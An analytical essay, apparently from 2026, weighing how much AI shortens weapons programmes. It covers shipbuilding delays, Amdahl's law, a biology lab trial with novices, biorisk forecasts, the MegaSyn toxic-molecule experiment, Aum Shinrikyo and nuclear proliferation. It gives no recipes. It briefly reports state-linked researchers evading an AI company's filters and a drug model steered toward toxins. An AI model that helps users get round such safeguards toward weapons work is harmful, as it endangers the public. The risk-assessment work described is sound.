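To recover some of the lost time, the shipbuilders sent all the major components early to a yard in Groton, Connecticut, that had workers to spare. The shipbuilders still have to complete those components and assemble the boat. They hope to gain more than a year, but they have not yet shown the consistent improvement in construction that the Navy requires before it will change its date. The plan could also cause new delays. Workers have less room to move as a hull fills with equipment, so doing jobs out of order can slow construction.

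The same two companies build the Virginia-class attack submarine. They are completing about one a year, half the Navy's goal, and the two they delivered in 2025 were each more than three years late. GAO blames late deliveries of material and a shortage of experienced workers. The Virginia design is more than 25 years old, so even a perfect AI designer would not have got those two boats delivered much earlier. AI might help suppliers plan their deliveries, but it would be slower to replace experienced shipbuilders.

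Existing weapons can be slow to change too. According to Generous and colleagues, even modest modifications to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The same limit applies to any job made up of stages. Let $p$ be the share of the original time that goes on the work AI accelerates, and let $s$ be the speed-up of that work. The rest still takes $1-p$ of the original time, and the accelerated part takes $p/s$. The speed-up of the whole job is therefore

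$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the earlier example of a ten-year missile programme, design accounts for 30 percent of the time. If AI makes design ten times faster, $S$ is $1/(0.7 + 0.03)$, or about 1.37, and the programme takes 7.3 years. With an infinite speed-up, it takes 7 years. If design sped up by 45,000 times, as weather simulation did with FourCastNet, the three years of design work would take 35 minutes, and the whole programme would still take just over seven years.

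The table gives the length of a ten-year programme, in years, for different values of $p$ and $s$.

| Share of the work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 60 percent | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Doubling the speed of tasks that take up 60 percent of a programme's time saves as much time as eliminating tasks that take up 30 percent. A state that wants weapons sooner may therefore gain more from a tool that modestly speeds up manufacturing and testing than from one that greatly speeds up design alone.

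The table also gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last. Suppose two states start the same programme together, and AI makes design ten times faster for one and twice as fast for the other. The leader finishes 1.2 years ahead, a short lead compared with the four years during which only the United States had the atomic bomb. If AI accelerated 90 percent of the work by the same two amounts, the gap would be 3.6 years. The claim that a lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons therefore depends heavily on how much of the programme AI can speed up.

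Amdahl's law is a simplification that assumes the stages follow one another and that speeding up work does not change its quality. The formula would understate the time saved if AI produced better designs that failed fewer tests, and could overstate it if hundreds of designs had to wait for one test range. It also describes how long a single programme takes. AI might instead let the same engineers run several programmes at once, which would give a state more weapons to choose from without making any of them arrive sooner.

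### Written code and released software

Software is a useful comparison because it needs no factory and AI coding tools are already widely used. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their output.

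Among the developers with AI tools, the amount of code written rose much more than the number of software releases. Commits, which are recorded batches of changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line as the developer types, by 140 percent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

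Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, so neither can easily replace the other. In their model, even unlimited AI-written code produces only a limited gain in releases.

The headline comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly. The fairer comparison is probably between a 140 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases. Under Amdahl's formula, those numbers would make coding about 40 percent of the work behind a release, though this is a rough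 estimate because the study counted output and the formula concerns time.

A 30 percent rise in software releases would still be valuable to an army. But Demirer and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other fields, because software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far. A missile needs safety certification, explosives and a production line as well as code, so its builders may benefit less. They may benefit more when they only have to update the software of a missile already in service.

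### Whether AI can speed up the rest

An optimist can reply that design is only the first use of AI, and that the same models could also run simulations, plan tests, lay out factories, find a second supplier for a late part and draft contracts. Each of these uses would raise $p$, and the table shows how quickly the benefit would grow. Adherents of the dominance doctrine in effect expect $p$ to approach 1. Small drones already have much shorter production cycles than submarines, so there is less delay between improving a design and building it.

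Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describe how informed opinion is divided on whether AI will speed up science. Jason Pruet, who also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, wrote this one at OpenAI, so he has an interest in the answer. The paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. It also quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that there are "very few measurements of its impact" and call for large studies.

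The worry about wrong theories is serious for nuclear weapons. Genesis will have no new data from nuclear tests, at least for now, according to Scientific American. Scientists instead use giant X-ray machines to film mock materials as they implode. A model trained on old tests and these experiments might predict familiar designs very well but be wrong about an unfamiliar one, and its users would have no full test to reveal the error.

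Pruet and colleagues also describe how AI could matter without speeding up American shipyards. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia submarines had first deployed, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. Slow fielding would then be a danger to the state that owns the submarines. But a rival would have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and keep them working, and Amdahl's law would apply to that programme too.

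Armed forces also have to be able to use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well it is assimilated, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. GAO found that few weapon programmes are developing proper digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update as the real one changes. The Columbia programme has a 3D model of some systems but no plan for a twin. Many programmes therefore have plenty of room for improvement, but AI would have little up-to-date data to work with in them.

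A convincing test of the optimist's reply would compare similar programmes, factories or shipyards with and without AI tools, and follow them past the prototype. Waiting for GAO's average to fall would take too long, since a typical major programme that starts in 2026 will not field anything until the late 2030s. Researchers could sooner measure how long contracts take to award, how many designs fail their first test, how late parts arrive and how many hours workers spend redoing work. The Virginia yards would be a good place to start. If they reached two submarines a year without a matching rise in workers or spending, and the improvement began where they had introduced AI, that would be strong evidence that AI can shorten the slow part of making a weapon.

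## AI help with biological weapons

Biology researchers have compared beginners who were given AI with a similar group who were not, watching both groups work in a real laboratory. Weapons programmes still lack this kind of comparison.

*The New Danger*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, describes a biological weapon as an agent, such as a bacterium, virus or toxin, and a system for spreading it. Its maker has to obtain the agent, produce it, check that it works and deliver it to people. Someone without training could fail at any of these steps, while a state laboratory may already have mastered several of them. Evidence about how much AI helps a beginner therefore does not show how much it helps a professional.

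### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, improve beginners' laboratory skills. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

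Each participant worked alone on five tasks modelled on how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the work began.

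Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered participants.

Less demanding measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 percent chance of containing the true ratio, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to it more than doubling their chances. The researchers ran this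 analysis because so few people had finished the individual tasks, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to measure.

### What the null result rules out

Almost everyone had expected the novices to do better. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares some of their median forecasts with the trial's results and with the assumptions Hong and colleagues used to plan it.

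| Percentage completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Virologists' forecast | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8 | 16 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Because success rates were low, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial like theirs would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17 percent, the chance would be 73 percent.

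The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they had no effect. Whether the effects it could have missed would be dangerous is a matter of judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models how test results might translate into the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. One condition it considers is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for Hong and colleagues' main result corresponds to a rise of almost eleven points, though on simplified tasks, so their trial does not quite rule out a change of that size.

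The conditions of the trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a terrorist would not have, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work only in four-hour sessions and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might spend years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

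Newer models have also surpassed those used in the trial, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They had just overestimated AI, and their new predictions were cautious. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so the same people could now be underestimating it.

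### Test scores and laboratory skill

Expectations were so high because models had done well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it and novices using LLMs scored 28 percent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

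The novices beat the experts but did much worse than a model with no human involved. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but the laboratory trial suggests that beginners also have little chance of noticing a model's mistakes. Joe Torres, a co-author, says the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

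Many specialists think the larger obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University says such knowledge was essential to past state weapons programmes, according to the Romanian news site Digi24, which relayed a Guardian article. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle and create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

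The bomb-maker example applies only partly to biological weapons, because a bomb-maker does not have to keep cells alive for weeks. The trial still gives Brent and McKelvey some support. Experts had assumed that beginners would struggle to grow cells without a teacher, because the work depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded.

The trial also shows where better AI could make a difference. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model could avoid those mistakes even if its users' manual skills were no better. This seems to me the weakest point in any argument that the 2025 result will last.

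### How many people would try

The risk depends on whether people want to use biological weapons, as well as on their skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If there are many such people, he expects that one will eventually use it to kill on a huge scale. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, notes that terrorism is rare. He says most people do not want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the biological expertise or resources.

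Hong and colleagues' trial cannot settle this disagreement, because the researchers recruited the participants and paid them to attend. It measured how well people do once they try, but AI might also change how many people try. Participants with AI started more tasks, so a chatbot could plausibly encourage an attacker who would otherwise have given up at the beginning, though most such attackers would still fail.

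Known cases are few and ambiguous. Indian police investigated an alleged plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find information about ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear from Digi24's account whether the answers helped them. Amodei's argument also concerns untrained people, whereas one of these suspects was a doctor.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if LLMs gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but the researchers found that models already had. The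 experts' estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if the models had safeguards and screening was compulsory for orders of synthetic genetic material.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78 percent of the experts had doctorates and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Even so, the true risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now, because the experts were probably assuming that a model with a high test score would be a real help in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues found little sign of that.

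The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave a median probability of 0.3 percent for a similar disaster in 2028, and lowered it to 0.2 percent once they knew the trial's results. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance over a decade is about 2 percent. Their definition includes accidental leaks, so not all of that risk involves a weapon, let alone AI. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their estimate only to 0.7 percent. They evidently think motive, materials and delivery would still stop most attackers.

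### Trained teams and states

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, is more worried about organisations that already have scientists and laboratories. She thinks AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek account of the same Guardian article, reports that she considers this the most serious concern today.

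The trial fits her argument. A trained virologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and test the reply in the lab, which the novices mostly could not do. But Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich told the Guardian that AI will not make much difference to someone who already has the materials and facilities and intends harm. Lentzos and Pačesa could both be right if AI saves a state laboratory time on a weapon it could have made anyway. Researchers would need a trial like Hong and colleagues' with experienced scientists to find out how much time AI saves, and nobody appears to have published one.

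AI companies run their own tests, and their assurances have weakened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be certain of this for its current models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to that extent.

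Anthropic also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for dual-use research, meaning that the same results could be used for medicine or for biological weapons. It withholds the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm.

Claude mostly helped with paperwork and analysis. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for planned work to enhance the chikungunya virus at a military research institute, though Claude later helped edit some of the project's written output. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu in mammals. The filters had limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In about an hour, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a third user on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.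 That project aimed to weaken the virus, so the filters allowed it. The last two cases involved designing venoms and toxins by computer, largely for stated medical purposes.

An application written in an hour might save a laboratory weeks, but the research it describes would take years. None of the five cases shows that anyone produced a dangerous organism sooner. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers with dual-use projects want American models enough to evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to adversary states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

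Outsiders cannot check these judgements without the names, and even with the names they might not be able to tell what the research is for. Anthropic says that Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in a programme like that could describe a project honestly to a chatbot and still be working on a weapon.

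The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that AI tools can reduce the expertise, time and cost of designing or making biological weapons. This is plausible for skilled teams, but there is no public measurement of it yet. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials, running experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or releasing one.

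### Viruses designed with AI

Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, some AI models learn directly from DNA, cells and genomes, and can propose genetic sequences that do not exist in nature. Enikos' summary of a *New York Times* analysis reports that scientists have used AI to create viruses that had never existed before. Digi24 describes AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments, though experts warned that the work raises urgent safety and security questions.

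The achievement differs in kind from helping a novice follow known methods. It suggests that a skilled team might one day design a pathogen for which no drug or vaccine exists. Digi24's experts place that danger further in the future. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that specialised biology models could change this. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that governments still have time to build layered defences.

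A virus that kills bacteria in a dish is much easier to test than one meant to spread among people. Its designers can add it to the bacteria and soon see whether it works. Nobody can safely test how a new human virus behaves in a population, where immunity, travel and behaviour all affect the outcome, and animal experiments give only a partial answer. A government that wanted to use such a virus in a war would therefore have to rely on a prediction of how it would spread.

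### Could a pathogen win a war?

Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer. The Conquistadors had not planned the epidemic, but it helped them greatly because many of them had survived smallpox as children and were immune. A modern attacker would have to create that difference in immunity deliberately, by vaccinating its own people against a disease that its enemy had never been exposed to.

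AI might speed up the design of the vaccine. The attacker would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people without making foreign intelligence services suspicious. Its allies and trading partners would be unprotected unless it told them. The virus could also mutate after release until the vaccine no longer worked, and the attacker would have no way to recall the virus.

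An agent that does not spread easily from person to person, such as anthrax, would be less dangerous to the attacker's own population, but the attacker would have to deliver it to every target area, much as with a conventional weapon. Anthrax spores can survive in the environment for long periods, as Fakti notes, so an army that used them might contaminate the territory it hoped to occupy.

Biological weapons are also slow. Their effects can take days or weeks to appear, while chemical weapons often act within seconds or minutes. An attacker could not count on a disease to stop an armoured column on a particular day. Disease would be even less useful for a disarming first strike, since it would not damage missiles, and submarine crews already at sea would be isolated from the outbreak. A nuclear-armed victim would probably have time to notice that something was wrong and keep enough healthy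 people at their posts to retaliate.

The defender would also fight the disease with quarantine, masks, drugs and eventually vaccines. These measures might not prevent enormous loss of life, because a new pathogen could spread faster than doctors could respond. But they would make the military effect even harder to predict, and AI could help the defender's scientists as well as the attacker's. The knowledge behind the weapon may also not stay in one country for long. Digi24 reports that American officials became concerned when Chinese researchers used a Los Alamos study of snail toxins to develop a tool for designing new toxins. The researchers said the tool was for medicine.

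Even if all of this went well for the attacker and the epidemic devastated only its rival, the attacker would still need to make the rival obey. It might avoid retaliation by keeping its role secret, since an outbreak can look natural, but it could not demand anything without admitting responsibility and risking a nuclear response. It would also have little to offer in return for surrender, because it could not stop a contagious disease at will.

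President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in 1969, describing the effects of such weapons as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. The Soviet Union kept a large programme despite its nuclear arsenal, so at least some of its leaders must have seen a use for it, though they never had to demonstrate that use in a war.

A weaker state might want a pathogen to deter an invader by threatening a catastrophe that neither side could control. The threat would work only if the invader knew about it, but announcing the arsenal would give the invader a reason to prepare vaccines. For any of the 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, it would also mean admitting a violation. Guerra discusses ways to discourage biological attacks. A country that can contain outbreaks quickly gives its enemies less reason to attempt such an attack.

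Terrorists face fewer of these difficulties, because they do not need to protect a population of their own, time the outbreak to a military campaign or negotiate afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative rehearsed a response to such an attack in its enterovirus exercise, but did not estimate how likely one is. Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state programme. The threat of retaliation that restrains a government would mean little to a group that expected to die in the attack. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence.

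## AI help with chemical and nuclear weapons

The novices in the biology trial had all the materials they needed, but most still failed, partly because the work required hands-on skill. Chemical weapons depend less on this skill, and nuclear weapons require large-scale industry. AI can spread knowledge, so its effect on either weapon depends on how much a lack of knowledge has kept that weapon rare.

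### Forty thousand predicted poisons

The best-known demonstration of AI in this field began as a thought experiment for a conference held by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI software called MegaSyn to propose new drugs and normally steers it away from toxic molecules. For the experiment, the company's researchers steered MegaSyn towards toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, using open data and a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

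Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the work in a 2022 commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. It compares the molecules' predicted lethal doses in animals with that of a notorious nerve agent. Many were deadlier by a model's estimate, but the researchers did not make or test any of the new molecules.

The Sciencebase blog post *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* objects that the AI could be wrong and that perhaps none of the compounds is toxic. The list included known chemical weapons, so some of the compounds are toxic, but the doubt is reasonable for the new molecules. Finding the known weapons is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had asked for molecules similar to a known nerve agent.

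A correct toxicity score would cover only one property of a weapon. The maker would also have to find out whether the molecule could be produced, stored and spread. A laboratory that made and tested one candidate a day would need about 110 years to get through the list. A weapons programme would need only a few successes, but states already have agents that work. A new one would be worth developing mainly if an enemy's detectors and treatments failed against it, which a toxicity score does not measure.

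The experiment is better evidence that the capability was ordinary. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The experiment fits his co-author Filippa Lentzos's concern about people who already have expertise, because running it required a drug-discovery team and using the results would require chemists.

Chatbots could be more useful to people without that training. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and described a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk. Both companies group chemical weapons with biological ones, so their ratings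 reveal little about chemical risk alone.

### A cult with trained chemists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, is the main historical case of a private group that tried to make several kinds of weapon of mass destruction. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect began with biological weapons, and its early attacks with a toxin went unnoticed because the toxin was harmless. It released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993 but injured nobody.

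The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

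Even so, Aum fell far short of its aims. It had plenty of money and trained chemists, and it planned to produce nerve agent by the ton, but its plant never worked as intended. It rushed its attack on Tokyo because it expected a police raid, and it used an impure product and a crude means of spreading it. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on key insiders to describe the cult's difficulties in making its weapons. The Madrid train bombers of 2004, by contrast, killed about 190 people with ordinary explosives.

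An AI adviser might have helped Aum's chemists diagnose the problems in their plant, but it could not have kept the police away. A group with no chemists might gain more, since Danzig's remark about the recipe applies only to people with the right training. There appears to be no public trial of whether a model can replace that training, so the claim that AI would let such a group match Aum is untested.

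Aum Shinrikyo wanted nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, but it never came close to producing a nuclear bomb. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats both efforts as complex engineering projects.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials wondered how much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear bomb was still secret. In spring 1964, when four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, with "n" standing for the unknown number of countries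 that might one day have a nuclear weapon.

The participants took three years. The experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records. The participants later told journalists that their device, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders can't check this. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) notes that the Energy Department removed specific conclusions about the design's practicability before releasing the report.

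*Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on Restricted Data, a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, objects to headlines that credited the physicists with building a bomb. They had a design on paper, and making the material and the device would have been far harder. The lesson for policy is that governments cannot rely on ignorance of physics to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

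If three beginners could design a nuclear weapon in three years with a 1960s library, a model that did the same work in an afternoon would save at most three years. It might save nothing, because a state can design the weapon while it builds the plants that make the fissile material. If the design takes three years and the material takes ten, the state waits ten years for its first bomb with or without the model.

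### Material, plants and inspectors

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state that wants to make its own fissile material has to build and run industrial plants for years. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that these plants are large or give off detectable emissions, whereas the last stages of making a weapon can fit into small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which constrains a weapons programme and gives warning of it.

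Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. The agency uses visits, seals, cameras and operating records, and aims for roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. But inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and the agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

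Discovery can also end a programme, because a plant can't be moved and can be bombed. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. A proliferator has to stay hidden, or be strong enough to survive discovery, until it has produced the material.

A small group cannot build such plants, so it would have to steal the material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops where AI and nuclear experts considered this danger. The forum, an industry body for AI companies, concluded that getting high-quality material is a malicious actor's main obstacle, more than getting hazardous knowledge. Several independent layers of physical and computer security protect the material, and they are strictest for the most sensitive stocks.

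That conclusion rests on expert judgement, as the forum tested no models. It excluded weapons design because the subject would have required classified information. Its experts also thought AI might weaken the existing protection by piecing together scattered public information about a site, helping to plan an attack, or deceiving staff. They described these as theoretical possibilities that need more research.

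### Whether AI could help a state hide a programme

Allison and Herzog make the most developed case that the material constraint could loosen. They argue that AI may replace scarce experts, and that it could help produce fissile material as well as design weapons. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build models that are good at all of science and engineering, and some of that skill applies to weapons work, even though the companies have no reason to build a tool for proliferators. Combined with better simulation and manufacturing tools, such models could let a state run a smaller and less visible programme, with fewer foreign purchases for intelligence agencies to notice.

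Their model of this contest gives each side a score. Let $P(t)$ be the ability of proliferators to avoid detection at time $t$, and $D(t)$ the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect them. The relative advantage is

$$RAI(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

$P$ starts at 20 and $D$ at 50, so detectors begin well ahead. $P$ then grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while $D$ rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt every 20 years. In some runs that rate can rise up to fourfold once proliferators have a large lead, on the assumption that the lead would tempt more governments to try.

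The table shows the resulting probability that at least one weapons programme goes undetected in ten years. "Early investment" means three large improvements in detection, the first after a year.

| Initial doubling time of proliferators' abilities | Usual detection, constant temptation | Usual detection, rising temptation | Early investment, rising temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
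| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The figures depend heavily on the assumed scores, which nobody has measured. With the usual improvements, detection reaches only 59 by the end of the decade, while concealment can reach about twice that. Concealment therefore overtakes detection after a little over six years even in the slowest case, where AI stops at roughly the level of a capable graduate student. Someone who doubts that AI can hide a large plant from satellites would set a lower ceiling for concealment and get much smaller risks. Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to predict anything.

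The model is more useful for comparing policies. Early spending on detection nearly removes the risk when concealment improves slowly, but detection cannot keep up when concealment improves fastest. In that case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into controlling AI models and giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues to the contrary that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as many have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt because states probably already have people who know how to use it. But people trying to detect nuclear programmes can adopt it too. Analysts already use AI to study satellite images and trade records, and the organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

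Specialists interviewed for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* also raised both possibilities. The study lists a greater risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism among the dangers, and greater confidence in warnings among the benefits. The arguments that AI could aid proliferation are plausible, but so far there is no public example of AI hiding or shortening a weapons programme.

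### Safeguards built with the government

An AI company cannot easily test whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because it does not know what the secrets are. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, began testing a Claude model for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had previously operated in a top-secret environment.

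After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, classified at a level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. To protect users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of them. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

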